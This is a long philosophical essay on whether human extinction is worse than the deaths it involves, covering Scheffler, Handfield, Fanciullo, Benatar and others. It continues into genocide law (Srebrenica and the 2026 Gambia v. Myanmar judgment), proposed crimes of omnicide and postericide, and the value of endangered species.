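So far we have assumed that people can live contentedly through the end of their species. Scheffler (2012) gives reasons to doubt this in *The Afterlife*, where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. He imagines learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth shortly after one has died at a normal age, or that everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Neither scenario shortens the life of the person who hears the news.

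Scheffler still expects the news to be devastating. He predicts that people would see less reason to do many of the things that now matter to them, care less about them, and be less convinced of their worth (quoted in Cholbi 2015). A doctor looking for a cure that will take sixty years to develop would have an obvious reason to stop. Scheffler thinks activities without such a long timeline, including painting and philosophy, would suffer too, because they presuppose an audience.

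*Death and the Afterlife*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book based on Scheffler's lectures, points out that people who have given up hope of personal immortality still find their projects and relationships significant. Scheffler expects the end of the species, by contrast, to cause widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair". The survival of strangers may therefore matter more to us, in one respect, than our own. According to course notes from Pomona College, his reason is that many other things matter to us only because we are confident that people will live after us.

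This is a prediction about human psychology, and nobody has been able to test it. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, were sceptical. Frankfurt replied that people would still have comfort, pleasure and whatever else they value for its own sake. It is also unclear what the prediction implies for people who choose to be the last generation. They might feel the loss less than people who become infertile against their will, or they might discover too late that they had misjudged what they could do without.

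If Scheffler is right, the contentment in the peaceful ending is less plausible than it looks. But the loss he describes in these lectures is mainly a loss to people who are alive. It adds to the harm to those who die, and someone with an equivalence view could accept all of it. Showing a further loss requires another premise, which Scheffler supplies in his later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* According to Fanciullo, Scheffler argues there that the value of humanity itself gives people reason, whatever their own attachments, to extend the chain of generations in conditions where those generations can flourish. Scheffler also gives reasons that do depend on attachment. In an abstract for one of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures*, he traces these to a conservative disposition to sustain what we value, and compares it with Cohen's.

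The embryo vault would do little to comfort the doctor, who needs colleagues within twenty years. It might comfort a poet more, if the new people could read her work. For Scheffler's argument, it mostly matters whether someone takes over soon and understands what they are taking over. A thousand years without people could do nearly as much damage as their permanent absence.

### Unfinished business and old debts

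Some people feel that extinction would be bad because it would leave humanity's work unfinished. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 of humanity's unfinished business. Parfit's hope for further progress in ethics gave him a similar reason to want history to go on. On this view, the last person in 2140 leaves mathematics incomplete and moral philosophy at an early stage, and it would have been better if others had continued them, whether or not anyone became happier as a result.

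James Lenman, whom Handfield quotes, doubts that humanity's end could be premature in the way a person's death can be. A person who dies at twelve has missed adulthood, because human lives have a normal course. A species has no such course. Our own time will look like humanity's childhood if people last for countless millennia, and like its old age if we disappear tomorrow. To call humanity's end premature, we would need to know what it was heading toward.

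Handfield distinguishes two things that someone who values progress might want. One is for progress to continue for as long as possible. He thinks this is a strange thing to care about, since nobody would wish that discovering the chemical elements had taken centuries longer. The other is for humanity to reach the highest peak it can. He finds this more plausible, but it supports survival only until the peak. Thomas Hurka, whom he cites, points out that many people think Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last two fights. By the same reasoning, humanity ought to end if it could only repeat its past achievements less well.

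The things people have already made don't give much reason to think extinction is bad either, at least once nobody is left to enjoy them. Handfield imagines a meteorite that destroys humanity along with all its art. In a second version, the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survives for a while, but one person first suffers pain equal to a hard kick in the shins. He can't believe that the empty gallery would be worth the kick. This seems right, but it only counts against valuing the paintings without people. It leaves open whether the activity of painting is worth continuing.

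The argument from unfinished business depends almost entirely on extinction being permanent. Builders abandoned Cologne Cathedral in the sixteenth century, and others resumed work in the nineteenth and finished it in 1880. Nobody now regards it as incomplete. Similarly, the thousand years before the vault opens would delay ethics and mathematics without leaving them unfinished.

In a 2020 paper that Fanciullo discusses, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that humanity would wrong past people by going extinct. They say those people made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of the species, and only future people with lives worth living can make those sacrifices worthwhile.

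A woman who died in 1943 resisting an occupation may have hoped that her grandchildren would live in a free country, and they have grown old in one. Letting humanity end a century later would not obviously make her sacrifice pointless. If she hoped for an endless line of descendants, that hope will fail whatever anyone does. The argument that extinction makes past sacrifices pointless is strongest where a sacrifice has not yet paid off, as when people have given up a great deal for a cause that needs another two hundred years. Even then, a long interruption would only postpone the benefit, so long as someone eventually received it. Fanciullo mentions a 2022 critique by Finneron-Burns that he finds convincing.

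### Who could object?

In her contractualist argument, Finneron-Burns applies a stricter test to all such reasons by counting only objections that some particular person could make. She assesses four candidate reasons as follows.

1. *It would prevent millions of births.* Someone who is never born is not there to complain, so this reason fails.
2. *It would end rational life and civilisation.* This might make the world poorer, but the loss does not belong to anyone, so this reason fails too.
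3. *It would bring pain or early death to people now alive.* They can certainly object, so this reason survives. It would be just as good an objection to a massacre that left billions of other people unharmed.
4. *It would cause psychological trauma.* People who learned that nobody would come after them might suffer the despair that Scheffler describes. They can object to being put in that position, so this reason survives as well, and it is the only survivor that depends on the end of humanity in particular.

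Neither of the surviving reasons applies to the peaceful ending, because everyone has agreed to it and nobody suffers. If a scientist caused the same ending by secretly putting a sterilising drug in the water, the people who had wanted children could object, and the scientist would have wronged them. To a contractualist, the permanence of extinction matters only if it troubles people who know or fear that extinction is coming.

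This is compatible with the example of the Shakers. Contractualism is a theory of what people owe to one another, and T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who developed its best-known form, did not think it covered all of morality. Someone can agree with Finneron-Burns that the last generation wrongs nobody and still think that something valuable ends with it.

### A loss for the last generations

Handfield arrives at a middle position by asking whose lives go worse when humanity ends. He divides what makes a generation's lives go well into two parts. Private goods are produced and enjoyed within the generation. Shared goods come to it from later people who continue its work. If humanity lasts for *n* generations, the well-being of generation *i* is

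*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ stands for the private goods and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for the shared ones, which depend on how many generations follow.

Suppose each generation has private goods worth 6, plus shared goods worth 2 if another generation follows it. If there are ten generations, the first nine have lives at level 8 and the tenth has lives at level 6. The tenth can raise itself to level 8 by having children, but then the eleventh is at level 6 if it is the last. However long humanity lasts, the last generation misses out on the shared goods. Viewed from outside any one generation, this loss is equally bad whenever it happens. The tenth generation still has a reason to have children, and the eleventh has no grounds for complaint, because its members would otherwise not have existed.

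In reality, the loss would probably reach back further than one generation. Handfield notes that if people gave up philosophy, it would be worse for a philosopher who had just died than for Plato. Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler, asked whether life would then be a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation's projects get their value from the next generation's and an eventual end ruins them all. Handfield avoids this by assuming that a project needs successors for a substantial time but not forever.

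The case is difficult when the next generation would have terrible lives. Even if that generation's private goods would be −10, the tenth generation could still gain its 2 points by having children, whose lives would be better not lived. Handfield thinks people will almost certainly face this choice if they last long enough. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it swells into a red giant some five billion years from now, and later still there will be too little usable energy anywhere. He expects the last generations to be reluctant to recognize that it is time to stop having children. This conclusion depends on counting future lives, though only the bad ones.

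Handfield therefore concludes that the peaceful ending is bad mainly for the people who live through it, and that how bad it is depends on how much they need successors. On his account, irreversibility can't distinguish one ending from another, because every possible history of humanity ends irreversibly and only the timing and circumstances can differ.

### How much could humanity itself be worth?

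Fanciullo argues against Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard together, because each counts some special value in addition to the welfare of future people. He compares extinction with a future in which people keep being born but every life is miserable, with no chance of improvement. It would surely be better for humanity to die out peacefully. So the special value can't outweigh endless misery, but how large it is remains an open question.

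To see the difficulty, take 1,000 future lives. Some are barely worth living and count as +1, and the rest are barely not worth living and count as −1. Let *k* be the number of good lives and *V* the special value of humanity's continuing. Survival is then better than extinction when

2*k* − 1,000 + *V* > 0

If humanity has no special value, survival is better once at least 501 out of 1,000 lives are good. If *V* is 200, 401 good lives are enough, and if *V* is 300, 351 are enough. Fanciullo does not think there is any reason to choose one of these figures over another.

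Fanciullo considers two replies. Defenders could say that the special value disappears as soon as total welfare falls below zero. It would then affect whether survival is better than extinction only when good and bad lives balanced exactly, and Fanciullo infers that it must be tiny. That doesn't quite follow, because a value can be large and still depend on a condition. If preventing extinction requires sacrifice, a large special value could justify a large sacrifice even when the future lives would be good.

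Defenders could also say that some outcomes are too different for precise comparison. Fanciullo borrows an example from Parfit, in which perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater one. In the same way, survival with 450 good lives out of 1,000 might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But survival with no good lives is plainly worse than extinction, so the answer must change somewhere between 450 and zero. Fanciullo again sees no reason for it to change at one number rather than another.

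He acknowledges that this does not refute the special values. It shows only that nobody knows how to weigh them, which he thinks should make us suspicious of them. The same suspicion would apply to many other values. No principle fixes how many millions of dollars a government should spend to save tigers, or how much extra traffic a city should accept to keep an old bridge, yet people don't usually conclude that tigers and bridges are worth nothing beyond the pleasure they give. The argument does establish that someone who appeals to the final value of humanity can't use that value to calculate how much to sacrifice for survival.

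Fanciullo himself prefers to count only the welfare of future lives, so he has no reason to regret the peaceful ending if those lives are left out. When they are counted, permanence matters because it makes the number of missing lives much larger. A thousand-year gap would remove only the lives that people would have lived during it.

### The pro-extinction view

David Benatar would welcome the peaceful ending. His main argument, from the 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, compares a person's existing with their never existing:

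| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. Given this asymmetry, a person who never exists avoids something bad without losing anything. Benatar accepts the extreme consequence that a life of bliss with a single pinprick would be worse than no life at all.

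Benatar goes further than the procreation asymmetry, which says only that happiness gives no reason to create someone. He supports his version by pointing out that we are sad to learn that people in a distant country are suffering, but not that a distant island has no happy inhabitants. Still, few of us rejoice over the pain that nobody feels on that island. If the missing pleasure is not bad because nobody lacks it, then the missing pain does not seem good, because nobody has escaped it. Benatar needs the two to differ, because someone who treats both as neutral will see no advantage in never existing.

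Benatar would have humanity end by not reproducing rather than by killing, because he thinks death is usually a further harm to people who already exist. He admits that the last generation might have a hard time. On his view, permanence is an advantage, because if the embryo vault opened after a thousand years, the suffering would begin again and most of the benefit he hoped for would be lost.

How humanity ends can affect a verdict as much as the fact that it ends. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) examines how people with equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinction views would judge an extinction caused by an AI whose values did not match ours. The table shows how the views judge the peaceful ending, a war that kills everyone, and a war that kills most people but lets the survivors rebuild.

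| View | Peaceful extinction | Violent extinction | Near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserving existing things (Cohen) | Bad, because valuable things lapse | The deaths, plus the same loss | The deaths, plus whatever cultures and works perish |
| Final value of humanity (Frick) | Bad, unless later lives would be wretched | The deaths, plus the loss of humanity | The deaths, but humanity continues |
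| Need for successors (Scheffler) | Bad for the last people, perhaps less so if they chose it | The deaths, plus projects cut short | The deaths, but survivors can take up some projects |
| Unfinished business (Bennett) | Bad if important work remains | The deaths, plus the abandoned work | The deaths and a delay |
| Debts to the past (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Wrongs people whose sacrifices have not paid off | Wrongs them and the people killed | Wrongs the people killed, but the sacrifices can still pay off |
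| Contractualism (Finneron-Burns) | Wrongs nobody if everyone agrees | Wrong because of pain, death and dread | Wrong for the same reasons |
| Loss to the last generations (Handfield) | Bad mainly for those generations, but better than a wretched future | The deaths, plus the same loss | The deaths, but people still have successors |
| Welfare of future lives only (Fanciullo) | Bad only if the missing lives count and would be good on balance | The deaths, plus any such loss | The deaths, and fewer missing lives |
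| Pro-extinction (Benatar) | Better than continuing | Terrible for those killed, better afterwards | The deaths, with no lasting gain |

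## Why is destroying a group a separate crime from killing its members?

Philosophers can set aside the deaths in an extinction and ask whether anything bad remains. Criminal lawyers also have to deal with the deaths, which are already crimes. Killing a civilian is murder, and killing thousands is usually also a crime against humanity or a war crime. The law needs a separate crime of destroying a group only if those charges don't cover everything wrong with the act.

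The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin, who had campaigned for an international treaty since the 1930s, coined the word "genocide" in 1944 from the Greek for a race or tribe and the Latin for killing, according to the philosopher Claudia Card's *Genocide and Social Death* (2003). In a magazine article two years later, Lemkin argued that the phrase "mass murder" was inadequate because it did not convey what civilisation loses when a people can no longer contribute to it. If the Poles had been wiped out early enough, he pointed out, the world would have had no Copernicus, Chopin or Curie.

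The argument from lost contributions is weak for a small people that has never produced a famous astronomer. The UN General Assembly gave a better reason in December 1946, in resolution 96(I). It also mentioned lost contributions, but it began by stating that genocide denies a whole group the right to exist, as homicide denies a person the right to live. Murder is no less serious when the victim had achieved little, and by this comparison an obscure people has the same right to exist as a celebrated one.

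Another lawyer, Hersch Lauterpacht, wanted international law to protect individuals through the charge of crimes against humanity. Martin (2026) recounts in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Lauterpacht's approach won at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, but genocide got its own treaty first. States adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948 and are only now working on a convention against crimes against humanity.

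### What a prosecutor has to prove

Under Article II of the Convention, genocide requires that the perpetrator intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", either wholly or "in part". It also requires at least one of five acts:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically
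- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* explains that genocide requires both the intent and one of the listed acts. Only the first act on the list has to involve a death. A government that sterilised every member of a small group, or had strangers raise all its children, could commit genocide without killing anyone.

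The words "as such" concern why the victims were chosen. If a militia kills everyone in a valley to get the ore underneath, and would have killed whoever lived there, that is mass murder. It becomes genocide if the militia also intends to destroy the valley's people as a people. "In part" is narrower than it seems, because courts require the part to be substantial.

A person can commit genocide even if the group survives, so the crime is closer in structure to attempted murder than to homicide, which requires a death. The rules of the International Criminal Court even allow a genocide conviction for killing a single person, provided that the killing was part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct or could itself have destroyed the group.

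The Convention is therefore meant to prevent irreversible loss, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the loss occurred, because the treaty would protect nobody if courts could act only after a group was gone. States have a separate duty to prevent genocide, which begins when they know, or should normally have known, of a serious risk. They may not wait for the genocide to finish, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

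The choice of acts does reflect a concern with permanence. Preventing births and taking children away need not shorten anyone's life, but they stop a group from replacing its members.

### Srebrenica and Rakhine

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 people, mostly Muslim men and boys, at the town of Srebrenica. They bused about 25,000 women, children and elderly people away. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Radislav Krstić, his lawyers argued that an army that intended to destroy a people would not have let most of them leave. They also argued that Srebrenica's roughly 40,000 Muslims, about 3% of those in Bosnia, were too few to be a substantial part of the group.

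The appeal judges rejected both arguments in 2004. They held that Srebrenica's importance went beyond the size of its population, because of its strategic position and because its fate would show other Bosnian Muslims what to expect. Killing the men also made it unlikely that the community could ever re-establish itself. The judges wrote that those who commit genocide "identify entire human groups for extinction". But they found that Krstić had known of other officers' genocidal intent, not that he shared it, so they convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide and sentenced him to 35 years.

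The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, agreed in 2007 that the massacre was genocide. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre, but not for committing it. On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. The judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in Rakhine State, as Human Rights Watch reported in *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

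About 815,000 Rohingya had lived in the north of the state. *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), by the law firm Aceris Law, reports that the Court considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths well supported. That is roughly one person in eighty. More than 700,000 others fled to Bangladesh. The judges found that Myanmar had killed members of the group, seriously harmed others and imposed measures to prevent births, but they did not accept that it had imposed destructive living conditions in the sense of Article II. They added that serious harm need not be permanent.

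The soldiers left no written plan to destroy the Rohingya, so the judges had to infer one. Their judgment has 62 paragraphs on whether Myanmar's conduct matched the listed acts and 96 on intent. They relied on the long history of discrimination, the sexual violence and attacks on children, and the army's hate campaign on Facebook. They also considered how Myanmar had burned Rohingya villages and resettled other people on the land. A court may infer genocidal intent only if no other inference is reasonable. But it need not be the only intent, since an army can fight insurgents and try to destroy a people at the same time. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) observes that the judges agreed on this distinction but disagreed about what they could infer from the evidence. The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other explanations.

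Both sides in the case had accepted the usual reading of "destroy", that the perpetrator must intend the group's physical or biological destruction, according to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026). UN investigators, however, had described sexual violence meant partly to break down the Rohingya's social cohesion and way of life. As Aceris Law reads the judgment, the Court held that a group can be destroyed without the death, or even the physical injury, of its members, but only through the five listed acts. Wrecking a people's mosques and libraries would still not be genocide by itself. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considers most of what the Court said about the definition a restatement of earlier cases.

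The judgment is final. Myanmar must investigate and punish those responsible, pass the legislation the Convention requires, and allow the Rohingya to return safely. It has two years to report on the steps it has taken, and the judges will decide the amount of compensation in a later phase, according to the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM's page *ICJ*). If Myanmar refuses to comply, The Gambia can go to the UN Security Council, which has never used its power to enforce a judgment of the Court.

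About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*. The judges could order their return only because the attempt to destroy them had failed. Even if Myanmar ignores the order, the fact that there are survivors who could return shows how far this crime is from extinction.

### Two massacres of the same size

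Suppose an army kills 10,000 people in a port city that has sheltered rebels. The dead come from all the city's communities. In the mountains, the same army kills 10,000 of the 12,000 members of a small people, because the government wants to destroy that people. The victims in the two places are of similar ages and die equally quickly. A lawyer would call the killings in the port a crime against humanity and the killings in the mountains genocide. In the notation used earlier, D is the same in both places, so something other than D must make the mountain massacre worse.

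Card thinks the extra harm lies in what she calls social death. People's lives get much of their meaning from relationships with those around them and with earlier and later generations. She calls this social vitality, and she thinks genocide is an attack on it, with killing as the most extreme method. The 2,000 surviving mountain people may have nobody left who can perform a wedding in their language, and nobody to pass their songs on to. Survivors in the port have lost friends and family, but most can go on being whatever they were before. Card insists that the victims of this extra harm are individuals, and she regards talk of harm to the group as convenient shorthand.

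Card's account explains well why sterilisation and the removal of children are on the list. It works less well if the army kills all 12,000, because nobody is left to live without a community. The dead have lost all their social vitality, but so have the dead in the port. Card could answer that the mountain people died knowing that nobody would carry on what they valued, and she does think that an injustice can make a death indecent as well as a life. But a victim who died in his sleep would not have known this. Social death also occurs without genocide. The sociologist Orlando Patterson used the term for slavery, in which masters cut people off from their ancestors and children while keeping them alive to work.

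In *Collective Action and the Peculiar Evil of Genocide* (2006), Bill Wringe focuses instead on the perpetrators. He argues that many genocides are the actions of a collective and show a collective evil will, which is more than the bad motives of many individuals. This applies whether 2,000 mountain people survive or none do, and it fits a crime that courts define by intent. But the army in the port also acted as a collective with an evil will, so to tell the massacres apart, Wringe needs to appeal to what the army was trying to do. One difference is that people in the port might have saved themselves by handing over the rebels, while the mountain people had nothing to surrender because the government objected to their existence.

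If Wringe is right, the mountain massacre is a worse act but not necessarily a worse loss. Suppose an earthquake killed the same 10,000 mountain people. No one would have willed the deaths, so his account would give no reason to think the earthquake worse than one that killed 10,000 people in the port. For the same reason, his account can't support the further-loss view of human extinction, at least when the extinction is accidental.

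Christopher Macleod argues in *An Alternative Approach to the Harm of Genocide* (2012) that the extra harm is done to humankind, which is damaged when one of its peoples is destroyed, rather than to individuals or the group. This resembles Lemkin's argument about Copernicus, but need not depend on famous achievements if the variety of human life matters in itself. On this view, nobody has committed a crime in the earthquake case, but the rest of humanity has lost something that it would not have lost in the port.

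Macleod's account is hardest to apply to the cases courts actually decide. Bosnian Muslims and Rohingya still exist, so humankind has not lost either people. One can say that it came close to losing them, or that the loss of the community at Srebrenica was a smaller harm of the same kind. On either answer, a failed genocide is less harmful than a successful one, which seems right. But Macleod then needs a further reason, perhaps like Wringe's, why someone who fails is guilty of the same crime.

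Larry May doubts that there is a special wrong to explain. In *Genocide: A Normative Account* (2010), he questions whether groups exist beyond their members, and he denies that genocide is worse than other crimes against humanity. He accepts that people can be badly harmed by losing a group that was central to their identity, but that harm has to be weighed against others. If the port massacre leaves 50,000 people bereaved and destitute, and the surviving mountain people are welcomed in a neighbouring valley, May can judge the port massacre the worse of the two.

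Prison sentences give him a little support. The tribunal that sentenced Krstić to 35 years sentenced General Stanislav Galić to life for the siege of Sarajevo, though Galić was not charged with genocide. Their roles were very different, so the comparison shows only that a genocide conviction does not automatically bring a heavier sentence. The Myanmar judgment may also make it harder for courts to separate genocide from other crimes. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, warn that the Court's approach blurs genocide with ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and doubt that this will strengthen the Convention. If they are right, genocide will matter less as a separate category, but two wrongs can still differ even when courts find it difficult to tell them apart.

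May's position is close to the equivalence view, but he could still agree that losing a people is worse than losing the same number of strangers if the survivors suffer more. He denies that the difference always exists or is always large. He and Macleod disagree most sharply about the earthquake. If it kills all 12,000 mountain people, no survivor is left to suffer the loss of the group, and May has no obvious reason to regret it more than an earthquake that kills 12,000 people in the port.

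### Could humanity be the group?

Suppose someone releases a virus to kill every human being. This seems at least as serious as destroying one people, but it is hard to fit into Article II because humanity is not a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. A prosecutor might try charging thousands of genocides at once, since every such group would be destroyed. But Article II requires an intent to destroy a group "as such", and the killer wants every Dane dead only because Danes are people.

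This difficulty arose in practice in Cambodia. Well over a million people died under the Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1979, most of them from the Khmer majority. In 2018, a UN-backed court convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese and, in one leader's case, also against the Cham, a Muslim minority. The court convicted them of crimes against humanity for what the regime had done to the Khmer majority, because the regime had not set out to destroy the Khmer as an ethnic group.

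The mismatch is greater when nobody wants humanity to end. A government might start a nuclear war that it knows could kill everyone, while hoping to win. Scholars disagree about how much foresight should count in deciding whether an act is genocide. Card describes Hugo Adam Bedau's argument that the United States did not commit genocide in Vietnam, because it did not aim to destroy the Vietnamese people, even if their destruction was likely and foreseeable. Israel Charny thought Stalin's famine was genocide because Stalin foresaw that millions would die, even though his aim was to get grain to trade for industrial goods. The government that starts the nuclear war might be guilty of genocide against many peoples on Charny's approach, but not on Bedau's.

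States could add humanity to the list of protected groups. They negotiated the current list, removing political groups that an earlier draft had included. The amendment would cover the man with the virus, because he wants to destroy humanity as such, but not a government that risks everyone's lives without that intent.

Crimes against humanity cover more of these cases, since they include exterminating any civilian population and do not require the killer to single out a group. But under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the killing has to be part of a widespread or systematic attack that carries out the policy of a state or organisation, so a biologist working alone might not be covered. A conviction for extermination would also be for eight billion deaths and not for the end of humanity, which is the same problem Lemkin saw with "mass murder".

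Whether the omission matters depends on which account of genocide one accepts. Card's account fits a slow extinction well, because people would watch the relationships that gave their lives meaning disappear, but it adds little if everyone dies quickly. Wringe's account covers a state that deliberately sets out to destroy humanity, but applies much less to the biologist, who belongs to no collective. Macleod's account extends most naturally to extinction, since ending humankind looks like the extreme case of damaging it. But when a people dies out, the rest of humankind suffers the loss, and human extinction would leave nobody to suffer it, so Macleod would have to add that humanity has a value of its own, as Frick believes.

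### Omnicide and postericide

Some writers want new international crimes to fill the gap. One is omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Supporters of the proposal argue that omnicide is a separate wrong from both genocide and crimes against humanity. They also think a convention against it is urgent, because new technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses could enable many states, and even small groups, to cause extinction. Another is postericide, which the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes in *Endangering Humanity*. Ecocide is better known and concerns the environment, whether or not people are at risk. A panel of lawyers drafted its most widely used definition in 2021.

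| Proposed crime | Conduct | Mental state | Does the loss have to be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecocide | Unlawful or wanton acts likely to cause severe damage to the environment that is also widespread or long-term | Knowledge that such damage is substantially likely | No, but "long-term" damage means damage that is irreversible or that nature cannot repair in a reasonable time |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intent | Yes, if the crime is completed |
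| Postericide | Systematic conduct fit to bring humanity near extinction | Intent or recklessness | No, because creating the danger is enough |

Of the three, only ecocide includes permanence in the definition of one of its terms. Permanence is still not required, because damage can qualify by being widespread instead, and the damage does not have to have happened yet.

In McKinnon's sense, humanity is "near extinction" when a mechanism is at work that, if it continues, will quickly reduce the population towards zero or kill everyone within a short time. Earlier sections used the term for a catastrophe that leaves enough people to recover. Population size alone does not determine whether humanity is near extinction in her sense. Eight billion people would be near extinction the day before a particle collider experiment went wrong and swallowed the Earth, while a few hundred would not be if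 a benign AI could reliably help them have healthy children. Our ancestors in East Africa, who may have numbered as few as 2,000 to 5,000, fall between these cases, because a disease could easily have wiped them out although for long periods their end was not imminent.

Postericide is much broader than omnicide because McKinnon includes recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In one of her examples, a fossil-fuel company quietly funds a way to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. By 2100 the world is about 4°C warmer, and governments pay the company to use its technology while they slowly give up fossil fuels. Fifty years later a financial crash destroys the company, the particles stop going up, and warming reaches 7°C or more. Everyone involved wanted to stay alive, and most were trying to help, so nobody has committed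 omnicide. Some of them might have committed postericide, although McKinnon is careful not to say which.

Deciding how much danger is enough is the hardest part of her proposal. McKinnon follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we can ignore exact probabilities once three conditions hold:

1. The possible loss is massive.
2. It is significantly likely, because people understand how it would come about and the conditions for it are building up.
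3. Preventing it would not cost too much, given the size of the loss and other important demands on our resources.

Criminal courts routinely convict people of creating risks that nobody can put a number on. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is guilty of dangerous driving, even though no expert has told the jury the probability of a collision. But jurors can judge that risk from common experience of roads, and nobody has any experience of human extinction.

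Shue's second condition is easier to meet for climate change than for AI. McKinnon herself places AI among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence and theory than for global warming or nuclear winter. If a prosecutor must show that people understand how the disaster would come about, a company could have a better defence the less anyone understood its product. Company leaders who publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% or more would make it easier to prove that they knew of a risk, but their statements would not show how the extinction would happen. A court could relax the second condition for dangers this large. It would then have to rely much more heavily on expert opinion, and experts disagree about AI.

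McKinnon argues that a serious danger of near extinction damages the security of people now and in later generations. She tries not to rest her case on the badness of extinction itself, which she considers hard to establish convincingly. Even someone with an equivalence view could therefore support a law against postericide. The law would protect people from being killed and from living under that threat, and its justification would not depend on what else is lost in extinction.

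No court could try a completed omnicide, because the judge and the defendant would both be dead. A law against it would in practice have to punish attempts and conspiracies, which the Genocide Convention already punishes alongside genocide itself. The threat of prison would do little to deter someone who expected to die with everyone else, though it might deter a colleague who was going to supply the virus. Deterrence is more likely to work against postericide, because presidents and company directors usually expect to survive the risks they take, but prosecuting them in time would be difficult. In another of McKinnon's examples, a US president who denies climate change wrecks the Paris climate agreement, and the worst of the warming arrives in his grandchildren's lifetimes, after he has died. A prosecutor would have to bring him to trial while the catastrophe was still a forecast, and his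 lawyers would call experts to testify that it might never happen.

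## Why protect a species beyond the animals that belong to it?

Card argues that genocide is worse than mass murder because people lose a community they know and care about. Animal species are a simpler case because, as far as anyone can tell, a whale doesn't know that it belongs to a species. The last whale alive might be lonely, but it would not mourn the end of its species.

Suppose a tanker is leaking oil, and the coastguard has enough floating barriers to protect one of two bays. One bay holds the last fifty Rice's whales, which live only in the Gulf of Mexico. The other holds fifty Bryde's whales, close relatives that number in the tens of thousands worldwide. The oil will kill every whale it reaches, and all of them can suffer equally. Most people would probably protect the Rice's whales. The suffering and deaths would be the same in either bay, so anyone who thinks the choice matters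 must believe that something else is at stake.

### What a species could lose

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III gave the best-known argument for choosing the rare whales. In his 1985 article *Duties to Endangered Species*, he described an individual animal as a passing instance of a form of life, which it inherits and hands on. If fifty Bryde's whales die, others will have calves and the form will continue, but it ends when the last Rice's whales die. Rolston called this "superkilling", because it kills the form as well as the individuals. He thought natural extinction was very different, because new species have more than replaced the old ones over evolutionary time, whereas people destroy species without anything taking their place.

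Rolston accepted some hard consequences. On San Clemente Island, off California, feral goats were eating three rare kinds of plant, of which only a few dozen individuals survived. Officials planned to shoot the goats, and animal-welfare groups objected. Rolston sided with the plants, although thousands of goats could suffer and no plant could. Someone might agree with him about the whales and still balk at this. In the tanker case, the value of a species only has to break a tie, but on San Clemente it had to outweigh a great many deaths. (His argument, taken at face value, would also protect the pests and parasites that governments try to wipe out.)

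Joel Feinberg had already rejected the idea that a species can be wronged in 1974. He argued that individual elephants can have interests but the elephant species can't, because a species does not want or believe anything. He still thought people should protect threatened species, but as a duty to future human beings. Peter Singer likewise argued that a species has no interests beyond those of its members. On their view, the coastguard could toss a coin, unless losing the Rice's whales would be worse for somebody else, such as people who might want to study them.

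Rolston granted that species don't feel anything, but he denied that we can have duties only to things that do. He thought that a plant can do well or badly without caring which, and that a species maintains its own way of life over many generations. A car can also run well or badly, though, and nobody owes it anything. Rolston could reply that people give cars their purposes, while living things have their own. This is a real difference, but it is not obvious why it should create a duty.

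Parfit's followers count the future people who would never exist if humanity died out, which makes human extinction look like an enormous loss. Counting future whales in the same way may give almost no reason to save one species of whale. If the Rice's whales die out, all their descendants over the next million years will be missing, but other animals would eat the food those whales would have eaten, and their lives might be just as good. The total amount of animal welfare might barely change.

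Lilly-Marlene Russow tested the value of species against some awkward cases in *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981). One was about two North American birds, the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole. Ornithologists had long counted them as separate species, but the birds interbred where they met, so the American Ornithologists' Union merged them into one. A species vanished from the list and no bird died. Nobody had any reason to grieve. (The union separated them again in 1995.)

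Rice's whale is the reverse case, because biologists classified it as a population of Bryde's whales until 2021. If species have great value in themselves, the coastguard's choice seems to have become far more serious when a scientific paper came out. A follower of Rolston can answer that the whales had always been a separate lineage and biologists had only just noticed. This answer works better for the whales than for the orioles, where the boundary between species is partly a convention.

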